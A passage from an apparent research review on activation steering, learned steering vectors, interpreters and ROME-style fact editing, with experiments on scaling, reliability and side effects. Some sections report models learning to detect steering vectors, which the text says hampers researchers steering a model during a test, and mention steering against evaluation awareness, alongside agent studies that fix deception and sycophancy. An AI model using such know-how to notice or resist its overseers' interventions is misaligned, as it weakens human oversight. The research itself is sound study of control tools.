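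Training a constant vector to copy the prompt's effect, instead of computing it by averaging examples, raised the score by 14 to 29 points. At a single layer, adding the gate raised it by another 9 to 25 points. Intervening at every layer helped constant vectors most, by 35 to 41 points, and removes the need to choose a layer. With vectors at every layer, the gate made little difference, perhaps because later layers move the effect to the right tokens. But on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, a constant vector trained to copy the prompt's effect scored about the same as a gated one even at a single layer (0.903 and 0.900).

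The results were different for instructions about format, such as a required number of sections, where a program could check whether the model had complied. Constant vectors at one layer satisfied only 11% to 19% of these instructions, depending on the model, while gated vectors satisfied 55% to 66% and prompts 62% to 86%. Training on the words of successful answers usually worked better here than copying activations, because one direction cannot reproduce everything that some instructions do. A single vector for "include several sections" also cannot specify the number of sections, and five of the twelve types of instruction needed a detail of this kind.

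Combining prompting with the gated vector worked better than either alone. Adding the vector at one layer to a prompt raised the share of format instructions satisfied from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points across the four models. This result supports steering more strongly than a narrow win over prompting would, because it shows that a developer who already has a good prompt can still gain from a vector. The experiment did not test a prompt combined with a LoRA, which might also improve on the prompt alone.

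People still choose the trait, the judges, the training objective and the final strength. The method also needs a prompt that sometimes produces the desired behaviour. Training only on the prompt's successes can make the method outperform the prompt, but it can't reach a behaviour that no prompt produces, so it doesn't help with Panickssery's case of a change that nobody can put into words. A model that follows instructions better should provide better examples for training the vector. The method might then improve as models do, without new design work, although the models in these tests had at most 9 billion parameters.

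### Vectors written from a description

Prompt copying requires a new round of training for every trait. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a second network to turn a user's written description of a behaviour, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", into a vector for the language model.

The second network starts as a copy of the language model with its last layers removed. It processes the description, and at each layer it can also use the language model's activations for the user's question. It outputs one vector, which the system adds to the language model's residual stream at layer 20. Training adjusts only the second network, to make the language model more likely to produce the answers GPT-4o-mini gave to the same question and description.

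Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on up to about 16,000 concepts from AxBench, each with 72 questions, and tested some versions on 500 concepts absent from training. Trained on all 16,000, it scored 0.608 on these new concepts for Gemma-2-2B and 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector on examples of each concept, scored 0.509 and 0.630 on AxBench's usual concepts. HyperSteer thus scored higher on descriptions absent from its training than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it was trained on, though the two sets of concepts differed. Prompting still scored higher than HyperSteer on the new concepts, at 0.762 and 1.091.

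Each tenfold increase in the number of training concepts raised the score on new concepts by about the same amount, so later gains required far more concepts than early ones. In a small test on Gemma-2-2B, deepening the second network from 2 blocks to 20 also raised the score on new concepts, from 0.549 to 0.623. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a steering method can improve with data and computation in the way Sutton's forecast requires. However, the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues caution that steering may find it harder to beat prompting in larger models because they learn better from prompts.

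They also measured how much computation training took per concept to match ReFT-r1's loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds the target answers. For c training concepts, they fitted the formula

computation per concept = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c)

in trillions of arithmetic operations. ReFT-r1 needs about 666 for each concept, however many there are. According to the formula, HyperSteer needs about 1,170 per concept with 100 concepts and about 139 with 1,000. The two methods are equal at around 284 concepts. HyperSteer is therefore wasteful for a developer who wants a single vector, and much cheaper for one who wants thousands. The comparison uses concepts included in training, so it doesn't give the cost of doing well on new ones.

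HyperSteer removes most of the hand design. Someone describes the new behaviour and chooses the strength, and the network produces the intervention. But the description is nearly the same input as a prompt, and prompting works better on new concepts without training a second network. SteerScope also ranked HyperSteer below prompting on both sizes of Gemma. Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests don't show whether users can stop the behaviour through their messages.

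*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a wider range of descriptions, including personality traits, truthfulness and lists of requirements. Its network learns what activations look like under a given description. In training, the researchers mix an activation with random noise and have the network predict the direction from the noise to the activation. For example, if the activation is 3 and the noise is −1, an equal mix is 1, and the network should predict 3 − (−1) = 4.

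The system steers by moving an activation partway towards noise, conditioned on a description of the current behaviour, then back again, conditioned on a description of the desired behaviour. The distance it moves towards noise is adjustable and serves as the steering strength. Unlike the addition of a fixed vector, this edit can differ from one activation to the next.

UniSteer used about 270,000 source texts and one network for each of three language models. It made the models express personality traits more strongly than every other steering method in the comparison did. It scored 77.7 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 54.7 for the next best method, but led by only about one point on Qwen2.5-7B. On ten AxBench concepts, it beat LoReFT on both Qwen models and lost to it on Llama-3.2-1B. On truthfulness, it was best only on the largest model. It hardly helped the models satisfy lists of requirements.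 On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share satisfied from 10.4% to 13.1% for lists of ten and made no difference for lists of five.

These results show that one learned network can replace many separate vectors over a wider range of targets than HyperSteer covered. They provide less evidence about how performance grows with training data, since Shi and colleagues report no results for different amounts of it. They also did not compare UniSteer on traits or concepts with prompting, the most important baseline to beat.

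### An interpreter trained to predict behaviour

A developer may want to know what is happening inside a model before changing it. Steinhardt argued that optimisation should take over the work of finding this out too, and he helped test the idea at the research organisation Transluce. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interpreter trained to predict text from a model's activations. The interpreter doesn't steer the model, but a developer could use its concepts to decide what to change.

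Each training example was a passage of web text cut into three 16-token pieces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed the first two. An encoder took its layer-15 activations at the middle piece and kept only the 16 most active concepts per token from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which was a copy of Llama with a LoRA, received those concepts and had to predict the third piece. It could predict well only if the concepts carried useful information. The web text supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to label the data.

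They then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user. With at least 36 million tokens of encoder training, the interpreter was about as accurate as a version that could use all the activations, without the 16-concept limit. Replacing the learned encoder with one from an SAE gave poor results, so training the encoder and decoder together mattered.

Huang and colleagues trained the encoder on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The decoder's predictions kept improving as training went on. The concepts also became easier to describe in words, as measured by how well a description of each concept predicted where it would be active, but this score levelled off at around 100 million tokens. SAEs with 50 active concepts started behind the interpreter but overtook it after 36 million tokens.

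To find the cause, the team trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These levelled off too, which points to the prediction task as the problem. The team suggests that the task may be too easy to keep pushing the encoder to learn more concepts. For example, the relevant concepts for a question about a male user included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder can use these names to guess the user's gender, but a person looking for a "male" concept might miss the connection.

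With more data, prediction kept improving, while readability improved at first and then levelled off, at least for this design and up to 144 million tokens. This is a problem for Steinhardt's hope that the incentive to predict well will produce full understanding. Training also depended on the team's design choices. In the run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive, and the team had to add a second objective to revive them. The team also chose the layer, the dictionary size and the number of active concepts. A better objective may remove the plateau, but researchers would have to find it.

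### When AI agents choose the method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents choose the method. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, and they tried to fix ten failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, writing training programs and sharing their scores.

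A method could use LoRA, training on preferences between answers, steering, changes to how the model picks tokens, or any combination of these. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general ability. The agents therefore had little reason other than the score to favour steering or fine-tuning, which makes this an unusual test of Panickssery's question.

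Most of the agents' methods trained the weights. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% used supervised fine-tuning on example answers and 28% used preference training. Steering appeared in 24%, usually as one step in a longer method. For disguised harmful requests, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. The rules encouraged training because every method had to return a set of weights. The short time limit discouraged reinforcement learning.

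For sycophancy, the winning method used steering to create a teacher. It pushed the activations of a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, which made the copy less sycophantic, and then trained the original model to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. This training moved the steering vector's effect into the weights, so the final model didn't need the vector while running.

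Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with fewer options. Each figure is the best method's improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score.

| Methods allowed | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus matching a copy of the model | 18.7% |
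| No restriction | 26.4% |

Being able to match a teacher's probabilities made the most difference. Chen and colleagues think that steering accounts for most of the further gain, since 74% of methods in the unrestricted run used it. However, the run in the third row also excluded preference training, reinforcement learning and weight merging, so steering may not account for all of the 7.7-point difference. Each row also reports a single run on one 2-billion-parameter model.

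For deception, the best method was to fine-tune a LoRA on the model's own answers so that user pressure would not change them. The agent placed the LoRA only in the attention layers to avoid disturbing facts and calculation in the MLP layers. The fine-tuning method therefore also involved the kind of choice about location that critics object to in steering.

The best methods improved all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had not used. As a side effect, scores for following exact instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These losses passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

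The study also tested how much human guidance helped. In 30 runs, the agents began with an idea from an experienced safety researcher, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point, with similar results. This suggests that people's choice of direction added little, though all the agents had read research written by people. People still defined each failure, picked the tests and set the rules, and Chen and colleagues say that the approach depends on having tests that can measure the failure.

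### Separating the place of a change from its designer

These experiments show that whether an intervention is learned or designed by hand is separate from whether it changes weights or activations. Reinforcement learning can find a steering vector for every layer with no theory of where reasoning happens, and an agent's fine-tuning recipe can rest on a specific theory of where a model stores facts. Sutton's argument is about where the design comes from, so it counts much more against averaging a few hand-picked examples than against changing activations.

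This doesn't establish that activations are the better place to make a learned change, because the comparisons differ in too many other ways. In the mathematics experiment, the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B have 131,072 parameters, the LoRAs about 2.4 million and the full model about 8 billion. A difference in accuracy could come from the number of parameters as easily as from where the change is made. Similarly, the gated vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-9B have about 84 times as many parameters as one constant vector. HyperSteer's second network for Gemma-2-2B has about as many parameters as the model it steers, roughly 70 times as many as 16,000 separate vectors.

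The experiments don't match training computation well either. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* claims that vectors drastically reduce it, but reports training times only by model (about 2.5 to 120 hours on 16 processors), not by method. All three methods sampled the same number of attempts per problem, and adding vectors doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate each attempt. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so the computation behind their results also includes a long search.

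A fair test would be to train vectors, LoRAs and full models on the same data with the same total computation, then repeat this with more of both. If the vectors fell further behind the other two as data and computation increased, that would be evidence against steering even when it is learned.

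## Experiments on model size, reliability and transfer

Sutton's forecast is about what happens as resources, including model size, grow. If fixed steering vectors work less well in larger models, developers who rely on them are using a method that becomes less effective as training improves. If the vectors work as well or better, the forecast is a weaker argument against steering. Few researchers have measured this directly, and their results conflict.

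### Fixed vectors in larger models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied CAA to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions about one behaviour, added a vector at one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in the probability of the intended answer. The change was smaller in larger models, and they summarised it with a formula:

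y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion.

The formula has three adjustable constants, and the team fitted it to three models. A curve of this kind can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so the fit does not test the formula. The formula also fails outside the range of the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it predicts a change in probability of 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.657 = 1.66, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. Above about 20 billion parameters, it predicts almost no further decline.

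One behaviour was harder to shift in the two larger models than in the smallest. Ali and colleagues guess that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. A simpler possibility is that the larger models needed a higher steering strength. The paper describes a search over layers but not over strengths, and the same vector makes less difference when the activations it is added to are larger. A developer moving to a larger Llama 2 would therefore have to retune the strength before concluding that the method had failed. The layer is easier to guess, because the effect peaked about 40% of the way through the network.

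*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in Pythia, a family of language models without chat training. It predicts that a concept will be steerable if a simple linear readout of the activations is accurate enough. By this criterion, 5 of 23 concepts were predicted to be steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. The average measured effect of steering also grew, by a factor of about 3.4.

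Both trends could be real. The largest Pythia model in this comparison is about as big as the smallest Llama 2, so steering might improve up to roughly 7 billion parameters and decline after that. The targets also differ, since steering was meant to make a particular word more likely in the Pythia test and to change a general behaviour in the Llama test.

Results from other large models show no collapse. Hsu and colleagues found that directions with a fixed strength did about as well on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as on the 8-billion-parameter version. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method, which steers selected small units of the activations, raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ from 89.5% to 90.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 86.8% to 88.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These gains are small, but both models already answered nearly 90% of the questions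 correctly and had little room to improve.

The same paper varied the number of pairs of contrasting examples used on Gemma-2-9B and found that 300 to 500 worked about as well as 1,000. It presents this as a strength when data is scarce, but it is a weakness by Sutton's standard because a developer with ten thousand pairs would probably gain little from the extra ones.

### A narrowing range of strengths

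*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 LessWrong post, makes the strongest prediction about model size. It argues that steering must be strong enough to change the model's answer but weak enough that the model still functions, and that the range between these limits may shrink as models improve until no strength works.

Suppose an intervention makes a small model give the wanted answer at a strength of 4 and makes it incoherent at 10. A developer can use any strength in between. If a larger model needs a strength of 9 but becomes incoherent at 8, no strength works.

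The author had Claude test this on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and tried to steer them to say "owl". The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, Claude recorded how often the answer contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model could still solve.

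The usable range narrowed as the models grew, and the larger models had none because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The three smallest models showed the same trend on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet.

The test is small, since only one question was asked at every model size and each of the five coding problems is worth 20 percentage points. One commenter compared the method to 14th-century surgery and wanted evidence that more sophisticated steering would fail too. They also suggested that larger models may arrange their concepts in more complex shapes, so that pushing activations in a straight line moves them outside the region that later layers can handle. Xu and colleagues used the same idea, which they describe as a manifold, to explain their curves. Another commenter recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions.

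False facts may also be a special case. The author chose them because making a model believe something false resembles steering against evaluation awareness, but conceded that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague impression of being tested. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy, which makes each fact harder to override. If so, steering was so hard largely because of the choice of task, though the author still found the difference between small and large models worrying.

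A larger test of false facts shows a much milder trend. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) paired the correct answers to 150 factual questions with plausible wrong ones, then steered models towards the wrong answers at six strengths. Averaged over those strengths, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave the intended wrong answer in 24.2% of trials, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in 21.2%, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 in 14.1%. Model family therefore mattered more here than a fourfold difference in size. Incoherence did limit the larger Qwen model, which gave incoherent answers in 55% of trials at the highest strength.

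One commenter reported counter-evidence from Gemma 3 itself. They are developing a method that steers through the main directions of the weight matrices and finds its settings by gradient descent. They had tried it on four model sizes, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, without seeing "a clear scaling wall". The commenter was testing their own method and had not yet tried larger models, so the question needs an independent test.

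The author replied that better methods would be welcome but would leave developers dependent on someone continuing to find them. This is close to Sutton's complaint about built-in knowledge. If people have to invent a new steering method for each generation of models, steering improves only as fast as they can invent one. The complaint applies less to methods such as HyperSteer or the gated vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte, which a developer can retrain on a new model without redesigning them.

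### Recovery from steering

The prediction also relies on signs that models can recover while a vector is still acting on them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, where the feature concerned human body positions, Llama-3.3-70B first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability.

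The team set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer by doing so in 3.8%. The other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, improved theirs this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the models at different depths. They steered the largest model at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 layers to process the disturbed activations, while Llama-3.1-8B had only 13 layers left. The additional layers may account for some of the largest model's extra recovery.

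Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When the team gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B an answer that had begun off topic, the model tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. With steering, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those. Steering therefore makes a model worse at noticing and repairing a bad start. But the text accounted for only about half of the improvement after a correction, so something else also helped. A commenter on the Gemma post attributed the model's resistance to steering to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier parts.

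For a developer, a recovery rate of 3.8% is a minor nuisance, and the steered features were irrelevant ones that no one would choose for a product. The figure counts only recoveries with an explicit restart, so the true rate may be higher. Recovery rose to 14.8% when the team prompted Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Anyone who adds such an instruction to a steered model should retest the steering strength, since the instruction could also work against a useful vector.

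### Detection without resistance

A model might also recognise that someone is steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models not trained for this task almost never report steering correctly, and the best of seven did so in 8.1% of trials. They used LoRA to train each model to say whether a steering vector was present and which concept it stood for. On 121 concepts absent from training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected the vector in 95.5% of trials and named the concept in 71.2%. None of the trained models reported a vector when there was none.

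Larger models learned to detect the vectors better in both families that allow a comparison. The detection rate was 85.5% for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and it rose from 43.3% to 86.9% between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. However, detection worked only for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training. It failed almost completely for others, including some extracted from the same kind of data by a different method.

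Detection did not help the models resist steering. After the training, all five models in the factual test were easier to steer towards wrong answers, and the success rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain that untrained models often produced garbled text under strong steering, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. They conclude that the detection report and the model's ordinary answers depend on different computations. Detection is a problem for anyone who needs steering to go unnoticed, such as a researcher steering a model during a test, but it gives little support to the prediction that steering will stop changing what models do.

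### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even in a small model, a vector can help on average and still fail on many questions. Suppose it moves the model's output 2 units towards the wanted answer on six questions and 1.5 units away from it on four others. The average shift is (12 − 6)/10 = 0.6 units towards the wanted answer, but the vector made four of the ten answers worse.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study, found this pattern when applying CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and behaviour, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The effect varied widely between questions in every set. In several sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the questions, and it hardly changed some behaviours at all.

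Part of the variation came from irrelevant details of the answer format. In some sets, the vector worked better when the target answer was B, and in others when it was A or "Yes". The team had already balanced the training examples, with each label standing for the target behaviour equally often, so balancing alone does not fix the problem.

Steering vectors usually still worked when the team added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message, but they worked less well on average, and a few failed. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is inconvenient because developers mostly want steering for behaviour the model does not already show. Anyone relying on a vector would have to retest it, question by question, whenever the system prompt changes.

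The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, even though one had twice as many parameters as the other. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for the reason in the training examples. CAA computes an activation difference for each pair of examples, then averages the differences. If two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which points nearly the same way as both. If they are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second.

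In tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the activation differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups lay further apart along the steering vector. A developer can check both before steering the model.

The thesis also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors were noticeably different but performed about equally well overall, and they succeeded and failed on much the same behaviours. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to help with a behaviour that steers badly. Braun concludes that one straight direction is too simple for such behaviours. If so, the developer has to change the form of the intervention, because this is the kind of error that more examples could not remove in the earlier toy calculation.

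### Differences between behaviours

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each written answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
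| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think steering can strengthen a tendency but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is consistent with SteerEval, where difference-in-means did well on broad intentions but failed on exact words.

As steering strength increased, expression of a behaviour rose, peaked and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. The strength at which expression peaked varied by type of behaviour. On average, steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, so if they include the highest strengths, they overstate the loss of relevance at a well-chosen strength.

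Bas and Novak also found that the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict success (the correlation was −0.045). This seems to contradict the thesis, but the two studies measured different things. Braun measured the gap relative to the spread of the examples. A gap of 4 separates two groups cleanly if each has a spread of 1, while a gap of 6 hardly separates them if the spread is 10. Bas and Novak used the size of the gap alone, and they scored free text instead of multiple-choice answers. Testing is therefore still necessary when the gap is large.

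One benefit of using more examples was that vectors for a vegan persona could be applied at higher strengths before the text broke down. The developer therefore has to retune the strength after adding data, as well as for each new behaviour.

### Forecasting side effects

Choosing a good steering strength is harder when a vector has side effects nobody is measuring. SteerScope tracked eleven side effects, whereas *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the other 66. The behaviours include giving thorough explanations, admitting uncertainty and taking the initiative. The experiments used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a separate range of strengths for each behaviour so that the text stayed intelligible.

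Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable effect, depending on the model, so a typical vector had 22 to 33 side effects. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The average number of side effects per steered behaviour was about 22 in the smaller Gemma model and about 32 in the larger one. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it comes from only two models and their usable ranges of steering strength also differed.

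A single pattern, in which many vectors made the model either more expansive or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Less intuitively, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A common check for side effects, whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, cannot predict such opposite effects because similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. It explained at most 23% of the variation.

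Ong and colleagues instead predict side effects from text that the model wrote without steering. They learn a matrix W that estimates how activations at the steering layer affect those at a later layer, and a probe r that detects the other behaviour there. For a steering vector v, the forecast is the dot product of Wv and r. For the brevity vector v = (−3, 3), a W that leaves the first number unchanged and adds half of it to the second gives Wv = (−3, 1.5). With a probe r = (0.2, 0.3), the forecast is −0.6 + 0.45 = −0.15, so steering should reduce the other behaviour. Without W, the forecast would be −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3, an increase.

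The method correctly predicted the direction of the largest forecast effects 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at predicting the size of an effect. Its advantage is that it needs at most about 2,000 unsteered texts per model, while measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. A developer would have to relearn W and the probes for each new model, but could automate this. Because about a quarter of the predicted directions are still wrong, someone would also need to test the most important side effects.

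### From chat to agents, and to a retrained model

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by testing on single questions and answers. Developers increasingly use the same models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and call tools such as a search engine. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) varied the strength in both settings to find the point where a vector has half its full effect. The tests either raised or lowered one behaviour, and the agents used dummy tools. Strengths are comparable only within a row.

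| Model and change | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as an agent | Agent relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, raising | 4.84 | 5.85 | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, raising | 17.76 | 17.53 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raising | 33.01 | 20.64 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lowering | 17.05 | 6.19 | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B, lowering | 17.88 | 12.38 | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B, raising | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% |

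The vectors still worked in agents, but often at a different strength. For lowering the behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength in chat was 2.75 times that in agents. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chat setting would be too weak for an agent, but this was the only clear case where agents needed more strength, and it became uncertain under a stricter analysis.

The ratio between steering's effect in agents and its effect in chat depends on the steering strength. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B to increase the behaviour, the ratio was about 10 at a low strength and 0.84 at a high one. At the low strength, the agent had begun to respond but the chat model barely had, while at the high strength both were close to their maximum. Someone who measured only one strength could therefore report either that agents amplify steering or that they weaken it.

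Pinto also tried to predict the shift without measuring it. The method seemed to work very well on the first few models, but it predicted that the half-effect strength would rise for Gemma-3-12B, and it fell by 38%. For now, a developer has to retest a range of strengths in the agent itself.

Further training may also make a steering vector less effective. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied steering vectors for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. A vector that controlled an instruction-following model did not transfer cleanly to a sibling with the same architecture that was trained for reasoning. Developers who update a model should therefore expect to retest its vectors and perhaps compute new ones. A LoRA is also tied to the weights it was trained with, but a prompt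 only needs to be retested.

### Automating the retuning

Some of this retuning can be automated. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Another model labelled each answer as too weakly steered, successfully steered or too strongly steered. Only 11% to 23% were successful, depending on the model and method. These figures include every steering strength the team tried, so they show how much of that range is useless, not how well steering works at the best strength.

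The useful range of strengths varied between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. Strength values also did not transfer between methods or models. In two of the models, probe directions needed roughly 20 times the strength that difference-in-means vectors did. In the third, probe directions needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two.

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of an answer, so the model does not have to write the rest. The classifier compares the activations on those tokens with and without the vector. On new concepts it scored about 0.7 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Using it to guide the search gave nearly the best achievable strengths with a small fraction of the computation. Like the learned strengths of Hsu and colleagues, this method replaces a person's trial and error with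 data. The classifier has not yet been shown to work on large models.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the layer and strength automatically for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The procedure picks the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour, then the strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three general tests by more than a set limit. Raj then checked these settings on new questions without changing them.

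The effects on behaviour carried over very well, but with a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. That share was 72.7% with a limit of three points and 76.8% with a limit of five.

Some of the failures at the one-point limit probably occurred because the tests were too small. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. If a harmless vector changed 4% of the answers on a test of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the uncertainty alone would be about one point. A developer who wants a strict guarantee therefore needs much larger tests as well as a better vector.

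The search has to run again for every model, behaviour and direction of change, but it takes mainly computing time rather than staff time. A person still has to choose the tests. Raj found that settings that passed all three tests could still harm untested abilities, and that changes measured on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free text.

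## Experiments on editing facts in the weights

Bas and Novak found that steering is better at strengthening a tendency than at supplying particular facts. Weight editing is meant to supply those facts. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive after a model has finished training. Retraining the model to update one name would cost far too much. The developer would rather edit the stored answer so that the model gives the new name however a user words the question, while every other fact stays the same.

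The best-known editing methods also began from a theory of where models store facts, so they are a good test of whether understanding a model helps people control it.

### Finding a layer by causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It begins with causal tracing, a search for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times:

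1. It runs normally, and the researchers record every activation.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. They add the noise again but put back one activation from the normal run.

The effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to 0.01 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.31, the effect is 0.30.

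Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP layers contributed far more than attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

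### Keys, values and the rank-1 update

Each MLP layer has two weight matrices, and ROME changes the second. It treats this matrix W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that enters the matrix at the end of the subject's name, and the value Wk is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

To get a stable key, ROME averages the vector over 50 short random openings placed before the name. It finds the new value v by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes the model give the new answer without changing what it predicts after "The Space Needle is a". It then computes the new matrix in one step:

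W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and shows which directions ordinary keys use most. Optimisation finds v, but people chose the layer and the token, and devised the formula and the idea of a key-value store.

A two-dimensional case shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old value is Wk = (1, 0), so the required change is (−1, 1). For any key x, whose entries are x₁ and x₂, the formula reduces to

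W′x = x + x₁(−1, 1)

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

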